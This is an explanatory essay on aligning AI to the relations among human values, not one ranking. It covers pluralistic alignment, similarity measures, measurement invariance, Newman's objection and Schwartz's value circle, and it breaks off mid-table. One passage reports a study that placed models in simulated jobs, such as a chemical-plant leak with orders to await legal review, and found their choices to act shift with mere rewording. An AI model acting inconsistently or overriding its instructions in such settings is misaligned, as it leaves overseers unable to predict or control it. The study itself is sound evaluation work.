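# Aligning AI to the relations among human values rather than to one set of values

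## What it means to align an AI to relations among values

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence act in accordance with human intentions, norms or values. The technical part of the work is building a goal or principle into a system so that the system reliably acts on it. The normative part is deciding which goals or principles belong there. This is difficult because people disagree about what is right, and a single language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it) may be answering a Baptist in Texas and a Jain in Gujarat at the same moment. The instruction to give an AI human values is therefore still too vague for an engineer to follow.

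In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asked which principles AI should encode, and who has the right to decide, when people hold competing conceptions of value. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued that theorists should look for fair principles that people could endorse on reflection while keeping their different moral beliefs, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it in. Observing people cannot settle the question either, because what they do and believe is only a fact about them, and they may be mistaken. If a system learns from examples, somebody still has to decide whose examples count, and whether a sociopath's do. Although Gabriel did not take the argument this far, it also applies to relations among values. How people's values fit together is another fact about them, so it too needs an argument before it can guide a machine's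 conduct.

In practice, developers have mostly fitted models to something like people's average preference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training then favours the kind they prefer. As Sorensen, Moore and colleagues objected in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), this averaging treats differences between people as noise.

People who rank values differently may still agree about how those values relate to one another, and different customs may play the same role in different cultures. Perhaps an AI could align to these relations and leave the ranking to the people it serves.

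### Content targets and relational targets

In each of two hypothetical families, the Harts and the Moyas, a cousin has lost his job and asked everyone to keep it from his grandmother, who now asks about it directly. The Harts put honesty first and would tell her, while the Moyas put loyalty first and would cover for him. A Hart and a Moya could still discuss the situation without much trouble, because both see that honesty and loyalty conflict here and that either choice gives something up.

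A *value system* is the set of values that a person or group holds, together with their order of priority and the relations among them. The two families rank their values differently but agree, at least on this point, about how those values relate. A *content target* for an AI states which values or verdicts the system should follow, such as "put honesty first" or "tell the grandmother". A *relational target* states how values relate to one another, or how one value system maps onto another, without fixing which values come first. An assistant with such a content target will give an answer that the Moyas reject. An assistant with the relational target can lay out the conflict in terms that both families accept, but it cannot recommend telling the grandmother or keeping quiet until someone supplies a ranking.

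Content targets have a milder version of the same problem, because people who share a value can still reach different verdicts. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) describe two people who care about their community but disagree about a polluting factory. One defends it because it brings jobs, and the other opposes it because it poisons the area. They doubt that any single set of values applies to everyone. Their starting point is the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which describes a system of values that can support or oppose one another. Power and achievement, for instance, tend to conflict with benevolence. But Tzeng and Dignum report that researchers have no consensus on how to model these dependencies, especially when values conflict or are hard to compare.

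### Three meanings of "relational structure"

People who want AI to respect the structure of human values can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

They may mean the relations among values inside one system, its *value structure*. In a table of this structure, the entry r(i, j) is +1 if values i and j support each other, −1 if they conflict and 0 if they have little to do with each other, though real measurements use finer grades. The Harts and the Moyas both have −1 for honesty and loyalty. Two populations share a value structure if their tables are similar, even if they rank different values highest.

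They may instead mean a *mapping*, a rule that pairs the concepts or practices of one system with those of another. If one family honours its dead with speeches and another with silence, a list of approved practices would get one of the funerals wrong. A mapping pairs the speech with the silence, because leaving out either one would insult that family's dead. A mapping f from system A to system B preserves structure if r_B(f(i), f(j)) = r_A(i, j) for every pair. Conflict is symmetrical, so if honesty and loyalty were the only two values, a mapping that paired the Harts' honesty with the Moyas' loyalty would meet this condition as well as the correct one does. Ruling it out requires an *anchor*, something outside the table whose meaning is known in advance.

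The third meaning is an *invariant*, which is whatever stays the same under every mapping in a stated set. If the set contains only changes of ranking, "honesty and loyalty can conflict" is an invariant and "honesty wins" is not. If the set also includes mappings that exchange honesty and loyalty, a statement specifically about honesty, such as "honesty conflicts with generosity", may no longer be invariant. The more mappings the set contains, the fewer invariants there are. An invariant can also be a moral judgment rather than a relation between values. If every value system under consideration condemns torture for fun, and every permitted mapping keeps that verdict, then the condemnation is an invariant, and the search for relations has found a shared value.

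Invariance also matters apart from differences between cultures. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) test whether a model's verdict stays the same when only the wording of a situation changes. They placed nine leading models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors a chemical plant where a leak is developing and is instructed to wait for legal review. They wrote five paraphrases of each scenario, keeping the morally relevant facts constant. Rewording alone changed the rate at which a model took the action in question by up to 99 percentage points, and no model was coherent across all three jobs. Libert and colleagues call their conditions a floor for alignment, required whatever the target, partly because they hold that no single system can be fair to all its stakeholders at once. A model below that floor could not reliably follow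 a relational target either, because its judgment of which values conflict might change with the wording.

### Pluralistic alignment and its three usual forms

*Pluralistic alignment* means making AI serve people whose values differ without replacing those values with an average. The term covers several aims, three of which Sorensen and colleagues distinguished in 2024. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) still use this division to organise the field in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work up to October 14, 2026. They illustrate it with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

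Under *Overton pluralism*, a model presents the range of reasonable answers, here to expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access. The term adapts the political scientists' "Overton window", the range of policies that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it, and the model should output the whole set of such answers. They warn that a badly drawn window could create false balance. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want two measurements, the share of human-supported views that the model covers and the share of the model's views that people support. Both measure only content, so a model can score perfectly without showing that the exemptions are a compromise between the other two positions, or which value each position gives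 up. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this aim in training, so that even one small model learns to present several perspectives.

Under *steerable pluralism*, a model adopts a perspective that someone names, such as putting access for people with limited mobility first, and follows it faithfully. This also aligns the model to the content of values, though that content is specified only when someone uses the system. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) shows how easily relations among values can be left out. It describes a value system as structuring priorities and their compatibilities, but it counts a response as successful if it expresses each requested value at the requested strength, regardless of how the values relate to one another.

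Relations among values can still help a model represent a perspective, because nobody can state a whole perspective and the model has to fill in the rest. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) tested this without retraining any model. The procedure takes a group, such as the people of one country, and assigns random answers to a set of survey questions. It then searches for the set of answers in which each one is easiest for a language model to predict from the rest. With these inferred answers as examples in its prompt, a model predicted a country's majority view on new questions 71.7 per cent of the time, against 71.2 per cent with the real majority answers. When the examples were just as accurate individually but fitted together less well, performance fell by about eight points, to the level of a prompt with no examples. This suggests that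 the pattern among a group's opinions carries information that the individual opinions do not. The method brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and it reduced performance for Brazil. The final score also still measured agreement with a group's answers, which is a matter of the content of its values rather than the relations among them.

Under *distributional pluralism*, a model should give each answer as often as a population does. If 50 per cent of residents want broad expansion, 30 per cent want exemptions and 20 per cent want no change, the model's answers should split the same way. Formally, P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), where P_M is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x for group g, and P_H is the frequency of that answer among the group's members. Sorensen and colleagues noted that this requires choosing a population, and that a general-purpose chatbot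 has no obvious population to match. They also noted that the model would often express a common opinion even if it were harmful.

This form usually leaves out relations among values, though of the three it comes closest to including them and is the most easily mistaken for doing so. The spread of answers to one question is a *marginal distribution*. Suppose that half the residents of a town want car-free streets and half want more expensive parking. These may be the same people, or the two halves may not overlap at all. Each question splits evenly in both cases, so a model could match both marginals and still get the relation between the two views backwards. The two cases differ in their *correlation structure*, the table of correlations between the answers to every pair of questions.

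Differences between populations can vanish in a similar way. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measures how far each country's answers lie from the average of all the countries, then divides the figure for simulated respondents by the figure for real ones. A result of 100 per cent means that the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones. Across four models and two questionnaires, the prompting method that most often came closest to each country's real answers also reduced the differences most in every case, leaving between 14 and 59 per cent of them. Naming only the country in the prompt exaggerated the differences up to fivefold. The ratio measures only the size of the differences, so it could stay the same if two countries traded places on either side of the average.

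Wu and Bodhwani discuss this result as a "relational concern", but they place it among the checks on distributional pluralism and have no separate class for systems that aim at relations. Of the 70 works they collected, 29 met their stricter criteria. Because one work can count under several forms of pluralism, these 29 received 38 assignments: 4 Overton, 16 steerable and 18 distributional. These counts describe their collection, not the whole field. They also warn, as Gabriel does, that an accurate picture of public opinion does not settle what a system ought to do with it.

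### From proposals to training

As of late 2026, work on the relational idea consists of a few speculative proposals, a growing number of measurements on models, and little training. The proposals include *Moral gauge theory* and *Alignment from equivariance*, two online essays that borrow the mathematics of symmetry. When asked how to implement the first, its author replied, "I'm not sure."

The measurements mostly concern value structure, the first of the three meanings. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compares the correlations in models' survey answers with those in people's. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) and *Steering Geometry* (2026) look inside the models, and both report that the internal directions that make a model express particular values fall into roughly the pattern of compatible and conflicting values that Schwartz described. By contrast, Kang, Wang and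 colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, mapped which values shift in two small models when another value is changed, and found that the resulting graphs differed from a reference graph based on Schwartz's theory. But another language model produced the reference graph, so the mismatch is weak evidence about how the models compare with people.

Some researchers now train models on relations, but for purposes other than choosing what to do. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) fine-tunes models on how answers shift from one kind of respondent to another. Huang, Li and Shao (2026) make the most direct attempt so far in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*. They want artificial survey respondents whose answers are coherent with one another. They train one model on how often people choose each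 answer, and a second on complete questionnaires so that it learns which answers occur in the same person. Then, among the distributions over whole questionnaires whose marginals equal those of the first model, they look for the distribution Q that is closest to the second model's distribution P, as measured by the divergence D_KL(Q‖P).

One of Huang and colleagues' two datasets was a 21-item scale of Schwartz's values from the European Social Survey. They measured how closely related answers move together using Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1. For countries absent from training, a model that had learned each question separately misjudged alpha by 0.49 on average. The combined method cut the error to 0.03 and matched the individual questions equally well. A model can therefore learn a value structure from data and carry it over to new populations. Huang and colleagues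 apply this to market research, where simulated customers help to set a price and a stock level.

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, had less success when they put the theory itself into training. Their model had to detect which of 19 values a sentence expresses. They placed the values around Schwartz's circle and penalised each wrong guess in proportion to its distance from the right value. The gain was no larger than when the values were in random order. They later adjusted the trained model's final choice of labels without changing the model. This made the labels fit the circle better, but only when the values were in the true order, and it did not make the labels more accurate.

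## How two value systems are compared by their internal relations

To find out whether two people, or a person and a machine, share a value structure, a researcher has to express each structure as numbers and measure how similar they are. The usual methods start from a table or map of the values and differ in how much of the original answers they keep.

### From priorities to a table

Suppose that person A scores four values by importance, from 4 for the most important to 1 for the least, and gives care 4, fairness 3, loyalty 2 and authority 1. A simple relation between any two of these values is the distance between their scores:

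d(i, j) = |s_i − s_j|

Here s_i is the score of value i. Care and fairness are 1 apart, care and authority are 3 apart, and the four values form six pairs. If each value has several scores, such as one for family life and another for politics, the researcher squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. Either way, the table shows which values A treats as similarly important, but it no longer shows which A considers most important.

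Data from many respondents can be used to build a different table, the correlation structure, which describes a population rather than a person. Each cell compares two questions. It is near +1 if people who score high on one also score high on the other, and near −1 if they score low on the other. *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, which compares models' survey answers with people's, averages the answers within each of ten groups, such as Germans or conservatives, and then correlates those averages across the groups. These correlations can differ from those among individuals. Groups that value loyalty more than other groups do may also value authority more, even if the people within each group who highly value one care little for the other.

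### Comparing two tables

*Representational similarity analysis*, or RSA, comes from neuroscience. As Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe it, the method characterises a brain or a computer model by the distances between its responses to a set of stimuli. Researchers can then compare the distances between individuals or even species. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* illustrates the idea with Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo. The two cities differ enormously in size, but that doesn't show that their layouts differ. One could measure the distances between the station, the city hall and the stadium in each city, and check whether the same pairs are far apart. For two value systems with distance tables D_A and D_B, the score is

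RSA(A, B) = corr(u(D_A), u(D_B))

where u lists the entries above the table's diagonal, since those below only repeat them. The correlation may be Pearson's, which uses the distances themselves, or Spearman's, which uses only their order. A negative score means that values close together in one system tend to be far apart in the other. That is not the same thing as reversed priorities.

*Procrustes alignment* keeps the positions of the values instead of reducing them to distances. Each system becomes a map on which every value is a point, and the researcher turns one map until it lies as closely as possible over the other. If the rows of X and Y hold the points' coordinates, with both maps centred on zero, the best turn is

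R* = argmin ‖XR − Y‖_F, subject to RᵀR = I

and the score is the correlation between the coordinates in XR* and those in Y. The symbol ‖·‖_F stands for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries, so R* is the turn that leaves the smallest total gap. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, apply both RSA and Procrustes alignment to rankings of moral statements by people and language models. The condition RᵀR = I stops R from stretching the map. It does allow R to flip the map over as well as rotate it, so a map and its mirror image count as a perfect match.

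For two correlation tables C and C′, a researcher can simply subtract one from the other and take the same norm, which gives the Frobenius distance:

d_F(C, C′) = ‖C − C′‖_F = √(Σ_i Σ_j (c_ij − c′_ij)²)

The Frobenius distance picks up differences that a correlation between the tables would miss. Suppose that three pairs of questions correlate at 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4 among people, and at 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 in a model's answers. The two lists correlate perfectly, but the model's correlations are only half as strong, which gives a Frobenius distance of 0.53. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reports both kinds of comparison for this reason, though it replaces the Frobenius distance with the root mean square error, the typical gap per pair. The Frobenius distance equals the root mean square error multiplied by √(2n), where n is the number of pairs, so the choice matters when questionnaires differ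 in length. The 193 questions in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* form 18,528 pairs, so a typical gap of 0.1 gives a Frobenius distance of about 19.

### Factor analysis and measurement invariance

A table with thousands of cells is hard to read, and factor analysis summarises it. The method assumes that a few unobserved quantities, called factors, lie behind the answers and make them move together. For one question and one factor the model is

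x = intercept + loading × factor + error

The European Social Survey measures the value of universalism with three descriptions of a person. One wants everyone to be treated equally, another listens to people who are different, and the third looks after nature. Respondents say on a six-point scale how much each person is like them. Universalism is a factor that researchers can't observe directly, but if it affects all three answers, they should correlate. A question's loading is the strength of that effect. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* defines the intercept as the average answer expected from someone who is average on the factor. If all three questions had a standardised loading of 0.6, each pair of answers would correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* (Zercher, Schmidt and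 colleagues, 2015) reports actual correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.4.

Before comparing two countries, a researcher needs to know whether the questions measure the same thing in the same way in both. This property is called *measurement invariance*, and it has three levels, each adding a condition to the one before.

| Level | What must be equal across groups | What a researcher may then compare |
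|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which factor | Whether the same factors appear |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How factors vary together, and how they relate to other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The groups' average levels |

Configural invariance lets the intercept ν and the loading λ differ by group. The answer of person i in group j is then x_ij = ν_j + λ_j f_ij + ε_ij, where f_ij is how strongly the person holds the value and ε_ij is error. Metric invariance requires the same λ in every group, so one more unit of universalism changes the answer by the same amount in each. Scalar invariance also requires the same ν.

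Suppose people in one country choose answers half a point higher on every question, out of politeness. Their intercepts are higher, and a comparison of averages would wrongly make them look more universalist. The correlations would not change, because adding a constant to everyone's answers doesn't affect them. According to *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports*, metric invariance is necessary and sufficient for comparing correlations between factors across groups. Comparing relations among values therefore requires less of a questionnaire than comparing how strongly two countries hold a value. This advantage doesn't fully extend to raw correlations between answers, because a badly translated question adds error in one country and pulls its correlations there towards zero, even if the underlying values relate in the same way.

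Zercher and colleagues cite earlier work on three rounds of the survey, which found metric invariance for values across most countries, but scalar invariance only within countries over time. They then tested universalism in 15 countries over six rounds, with 90 groups and 173,071 respondents in total. Under the traditional test, which requires exactly equal parameters, they could compare average universalism across only 37 of the groups. A Bayesian test that tolerates small differences raised this to 73. They note that the overwhelming majority of researchers compare scores without testing whether they are comparable.

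Even perfect metric invariance does not determine a factor's sign. Since loading × factor equals (−loading) × (−factor), the data fit "universalism" and "the opposite of universalism" equally well. Researchers choose the sign by deciding in advance which answers count as high. Zercher and colleagues, for instance, reversed the response scale so that a higher number meant the respondent was more like the person described.

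### A relational score that prefers the opposite

The same ambiguity can make a relational score badly misleading. Two more people, B and C, score the four values. B reverses A's scores, with care 1, fairness 2, loyalty 3 and authority 4. C agrees with A about the top two but swaps the bottom two, with care 4, fairness 3, loyalty 1 and authority 2. Their distances are as follows.

| Pair | A | B | C |
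|---|---|---|---|
| Care and fairness | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Care and loyalty | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Care and authority | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Fairness and loyalty | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fairness and authority | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Loyalty and authority | 1 | 1 | 1 |

C's priorities are close to A's, with a rank correlation of 0.8, while B's are the reverse of A's, with a rank correlation of −1. But the distance tables of A and C have a Pearson correlation of only 0.4, and those of A and B are identical. RSA therefore rates B as more similar to A than C is. An assistant could learn A's table perfectly and still put authority before care whenever the two conflict.

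This happens because B's scores are A's scores subtracted from 5, which leaves every distance unchanged. Procrustes alignment also fails to detect the reversal, because it flips B's scale and gives a perfect match, compared with 0.8 for C. Correlation tables have the same problem. If every member of a population replaced each score s with 5 − s, all the correlations would stay the same, so the Frobenius distance between the old and new populations would be zero.

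Completely reversing a ranking leaves the distances unchanged, so A and B match, but exchanging two neighbours lowers C's score. With four values, that one exchange alters four of the six distances. In a longer list it would matter less, but a reversal would still score 1. A defender of relational targets might argue that A and B ought to match because such a target deliberately leaves the ranking open. That would be a good answer if no difference in ranking affected the score. A table of distances in importance is a ranking with its direction removed, and it doesn't record which values conflict. The Harts and the Moyas agree that honesty and loyalty conflict, but nobody could recover that from the distances between their importance scores.

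### Newman's objection

The general form of the problem is almost a century old. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that people can know only the structure of the physical world beyond their perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that knowing only this structure would mean knowing almost nothing about that world.

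Newman counted two systems as having the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that two members of one system stand in its relation exactly when their partners stand in the other system's relation. For example, a drawing with a dot for each person in a group and a line between any two who know each other has the same structure as the group, though dots are nothing like people and a line is nothing like an acquaintance. If we don't know what the lines stand for, we can claim only that some relation gives the group this structure. Newman pointed out that any collection with enough members "can be organised so as to have the structure W", whatever W is, so this claim conveys only how many things there are.

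Suppose all we know about A's morality is that some relation links one of the four values to each of the other three and links no other pair. The relation "exactly one of the two words has a single syllable" fits this description, with care linked to the other three. So does "exactly one of the two words contains the letter l", with loyalty linked to the other three. Neither relation has anything to do with morality, but the description doesn't require a moral relation.

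Newman considered whether Russell could exclude such cases by requiring a "real" relation, one that is more than an arbitrary list of pairs. This fails because real relations are too easy to find. For example, Newman linked four objects named a, α, β and γ by whether their letters came from different alphabets. Requiring an "important" relation also fails, because nobody can judge a relation's importance while knowing only which things it links. Newman concluded that Russell had to accept that we know at least one relation directly.

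Russell largely gave in. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, quote a letter in which Russell told Newman that the claim was "either false or trivial". Russell added that he had always assumed that what people experience overlaps in space and time with what they don't, and that they can perceive this relation. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the published letter, so the details of the concession are open to dispute.

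How much of this carries over to values depends on how much the researcher already knows. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz, 2017) distinguishes two readings of the objection. On the first, nothing has a fixed meaning, and a structural claim fixes only the number of objects. On the second, the claim picks out a definite structure and leaves open only which objects occupy which places, so it is far from trivial. *Is structure not enough?* (2003) likewise argues that the charge of triviality fails to show that structural knowledge is uninformative.

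Value tables usually fall under the second reading, because a researcher has said what the cells mean and often which row is care. A's table rules out C, but it doesn't show which end of the scale is the top. The harsher reading becomes relevant when a researcher is allowed to choose the relation or the mapping after seeing the data. With enough freedom, some choice will make almost any two moralities match, so a match is no evidence that they have anything in common.

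### What it takes to rule out the inversion

Procrustes alignment goes wrong by flipping the map. Forbidding flips puts B and C in the right order, but it does so by comparing content, that is, which values people put first. The added condition, det R = 1, allows only rotations, and on a single scale of importance the only rotation leaves every value where it is. The score is then the ordinary correlation between two people's priorities, which is −1 for B and 0.8 for C.

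Forbidding flips doesn't prevent the inversion on a two-dimensional map, because a half-turn is a rotation that moves every point (x, y) to (−x, −y), which reverses both scales. In three dimensions, a half-turn around one axis reverses the other two. When the axes come from a factor analysis, their signs are also arbitrary, so a researcher can't say that a map is the wrong way round without first deciding which end of an axis stands for, say, more concern for others.

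Directed relations look more promising, but they give the AI a content target. Instead of recording that care and authority are 3 apart, the table could record that care overrides authority. A then has six such relations, of which C shares five and B shares none. These six relations are A's ranking written out pair by pair, so an AI that followed them would put care first. Keeping only the relations that everyone shares would avoid this, but A and B share none.

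Comparing two systems by their arrows also requires the values to stay labeled. Otherwise, a mapping can pair A's care with B's authority, and so on down the list, and match every arrow in A to one in B. Similarly, a chain of "overrides" has the same structure as a chain of "gives way to" read in reverse, so someone has to know which relation the arrows represent, much as Newman said of Russell's relation.

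A richer structure helps to match values without shared labels, but it does not rule out the inversion. A's table is unusually regular because the four scores are evenly spaced. If the scores were 10, 6, 3 and 1, the six distances would all differ, and a researcher who had lost the labels could work out from the distances alone which value belonged in which row. But someone with the scores 1, 5, 8 and 10, who ranks the values in the opposite order, would have exactly the same table.

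The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had a similar problem in the 1920s with a far more elaborate structure. He wanted to define every scientific concept by its form alone. The visual field, for instance, was to be defined as the only sensory class with five dimensions. As Demopoulos and Friedman recount, Carnap saw that exchanging the basic elements one for one would always produce other relations with the same structure. To exclude them, he had to add the idea of a "natural" relation that people can experience, and he proposed to treat this as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman side with Newman and call the idea absurd.

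Adding an anchor does work. If torture for fun is added to the list, and A, B and C all give it 0, each table has ten distances. Care is 4 from torture in A's table but only 1 from it in B's, so the two tables no longer match. The correlation between A and B falls from 1 to 0, while that between A and C rises from 0.4 to 0.7, which correctly ranks A as more similar to C than to B.

The anchor separates A from B only because all three people rate torture as bad. An item that they all placed in the middle of the scale, at 2.5, would leave the tables of A and B identical. And if someone inverted the anchor along with everything else, giving torture 4, authority 3, loyalty 2, fairness 1 and care 0, that person's table would match A's exactly. The method therefore depends on knowing beforehand that everyone in the comparison puts torture at the bottom, which is an ordinary shared value.

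Survey researchers do something similar when full invariance fails. Under *partial invariance*, as Zercher and colleagues explain, the parameters of at least two questions per factor must be equal across groups, while the others may vary. For instance, a researcher might hold the parameters equal for the questions about equal treatment and nature, but let them vary for the question about listening to different people. The comparison between countries then rests on the first two questions. Comparisons of averages often fail to meet even this weaker condition.

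In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) hold that moral words get their meanings from their places in a network of commonplace beliefs. To define "right", they replace every moral term in that network with a variable. An act is right if it has the property that fills the "right" position in some set of properties that fits the whole network. Some beliefs in the network connect moral terms to one another, such as the belief that what is best is always permissible. Others connect moral terms to plain facts, such as that killing is typically wrong, or to conduct, such as that people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians. These outside connections anchor the moral terms, and without them Newman's objection would apply. Jackson and Pettit make a related point about people who merely intend to mean what others mean by a word: "samenesses and differences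 underdetermine what the samenesses and differences hold between."

Their outside connections may still be too few. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objected that Jackson's earlier version of the theory assumes exactly one set of properties fits the network. If the network's requirements are weak enough that some set is sure to fit, several may fit. Jackson and Pettit allow that people may end up with several consistent moral theories that are similar in many ways, but not enough to give moral words the same meaning. Some apparent agreements between people who hold different theories would then be merely verbal.

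Only a few anchors, or values with known positions, are needed. On a single scale, two anchors rule out a mirror image, and one is enough if it is at the very bottom, because nothing can lie below it. On a flat map, two anchors still allow a reflection across the line through them, and a third anchor off that line rules it out. A three-dimensional map needs four. The number depends on the map's dimensions and not on how many values it shows, so if two groups did share a structure, knowing where a few values lie would fix the positions of all the others. A mistake about one anchor would also carry over to every position worked out from it.

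## The circle of basic values and how far it holds across countries

Shalom Schwartz's circle of values, proposed in 1992, is the best candidate for a value structure shared across cultures. Earlier psychologists had mostly listed what people value, and Schwartz added a rule for how those values relate.

Schwartz defines values as broad goals that serve as guiding principles in life, and distinguishes ten by the motive behind each. He arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values are compatible, because one action can often serve both, and values on opposite sides conflict. Each value blends into the next, so researchers can divide the circle into fewer or more values. They often use four higher-order values, and *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012) divides the same circle into 19.

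| Higher-order value | Basic values, in order around the circle |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) |
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards), power (control over people and resources) |
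| Conservation | Security (safety and stability), conformity (not upsetting others or breaking rules), tradition (respect for inherited customs) |

After tradition the circle returns to benevolence. One main axis runs from openness to change to conservation, and the other from self-transcendence to self-enhancement.

### Why opposite values conflict

Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, trace the conflict between opposite values on the circle to people's actions. A person can want both freedom and obedience, since the meaning of one doesn't rule out the other. But when a boss asks an employee to do something she objects to, complying serves conformity and security but violates self-direction, and refusing does the reverse. If she cares greatly about all three, she will be torn every time this happens. Schwartz explains the circle by proposing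 that most people avoid such conflicts by favouring the values on one side of it.

If so, someone who comes to care more about conformity should come to care less about self-direction. Bardi and colleagues followed people over time in four studies, one of them with 811 secondary-school pupils. They found that when one value became more important to a person, compatible values rose slightly and conflicting ones fell.

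These conflicts are between broad motives, and they leave out many moral dilemmas. Schwartz's original survey counts honesty and loyalty as parts of the same value, benevolence. The Harts and the Moyas, who disagree about whether to tell the grandmother the truth, could have the same position on the circle. An AI that took its table of conflicts from Schwartz would treat honesty and loyalty as compatible and miss the one conflict that both families see.

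### From correlations to a map

Researchers look for the circle with *multidimensional scaling*, which turns a table of correlations into a map. A program gives each value a point and moves the points until values with higher correlations lie closer together. Two dimensions rarely allow a perfect solution, and a number called stress measures the remaining misfit:

stress = √(Σ (d̂_ij − d_ij)² / Σ d_ij²)

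Here d_ij is the distance between values i and j on the map, and d̂_ij is the number closest to it that would keep the order of the correlations. The points could instead form a line or a few clumps, so a circle is an empirical finding.

A half-turn can invert the circle, as it can any flat map, but here it is especially hard to notice because every value keeps its neighbours. If the ten values were evenly spaced, power would take the place of universalism, and achievement the place of benevolence.

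The circle also predicts how values relate to things outside the questionnaire. If religious people tend to value tradition, they should value its neighbours a little less and the far side of the circle least. Plotted in circular order, the correlations between religiosity and the ten values should form a single wave, roughly r(θ) = a + b cos(θ − θ₀), where θ is a value's angle on the circle and θ₀ is the angle at which the wave peaks. *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) reports such correlations for 54,673 adults in 29 European countries. The table shows each value's correlation with how religious people say they are. *Centred* ratings are a person's ratings minus that person's own average, which removes a general tendency to rate everything high or low.

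| Value | Raw ratings | Centred ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Benevolence | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Universalism | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Self-direction | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| Stimulation | −0.07 | −0.14 |
| Hedonism | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Achievement | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| Power | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| Security | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Conformity | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Both columns fall from tradition to hedonism and then rise again without a reversal, though the drop after tradition is much steeper than in a smooth wave. Self-rated health fits this pattern less well. Its centred correlations run from −0.22 for tradition to 0.21 for stimulation, but benevolence (−0.03) and universalism (−0.10) are in the wrong order.

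### Tests across countries

Schwartz's 1992 article reported tests in 20 countries, and by 1994 the tests covered almost 26,000 people in 97 samples from 44 countries. Schwartz could sort virtually every value on lists from different cultures into one of the ten types. However, according to de Wet and colleagues (2022), he wrote that the question of whether the ten types were complete "cannot be answered definitively".

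A country's map may depart from the circle because its values are really structured differently or because of chance in who was sampled. In a sample of 200 people, chance typically shifts a correlation by about 0.07. Fontaine, Poortinga and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations in *Structural equivalence of the values domain across cultures* (2008), using a sample of students and a sample of teachers from each of 38 countries. The theory described the average structure very well. Sampling noise explained only some of the departures from that average. The rest followed a pattern in which the contrast between growth values (openness to change and self-transcendence) and protection values (conservation and self-enhancement) was sharper in more developed countries. Student samples also fitted the average better than teacher samples, and Western samples better than non-Western ones.

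Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested the 19-value version on 53,472 people. On a map that gave each group equal weight, all 19 values appeared in the predicted order. They then rotated each group's map onto this common one and compared the two, one dimension at a time, using Tucker's coefficient:

φ = Σ xy / √(Σ x² Σ y²)

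Here x and y are the positions of the same item on the two maps. By convention, a φ above 0.90 is a match and one below 0.85 is a mismatch. All 49 groups matched on the first dimension, which separates a focus on other people from a focus on oneself. Forty matched on the second, which separates growth from protection, while Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly did not. Groups that scored higher on the Human Development Index, a measure of income, schooling and life expectancy, tended to match better on this second dimension (r = 0.48).

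These results probably overstate somewhat how well the circle fits. Most of the samples were made up of people the researchers could easily recruit, and in 19 of the 49 groups the average age was under 25. The circle fitted students better than teachers in 2008, so it might fit older and more representative samples less well.

The questionnaire reached metric invariance, the level needed to compare relations, for three of the four higher-order values and, after adjustments, came close for the fourth, self-enhancement. It did not reach scalar invariance for any of them, so Schwartz and Cieciuch warn against comparing averages between groups. Even so, the groups seem to share some priorities as well as a structure. Power ranked so low that the upper quartile of its group averages was below the lower quartile for every other value. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*,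 Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that the questionnaire measured all 19 values consistently among 9,590 people in China.

### Relations that change with national income

A map shows which values are closer than others, but not whether any two of them go together or conflict. In *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018) therefore examined the correlations directly, using centred scores from 466,047 respondents in 376 samples from 104 countries.

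| Pair | Place on the circle | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
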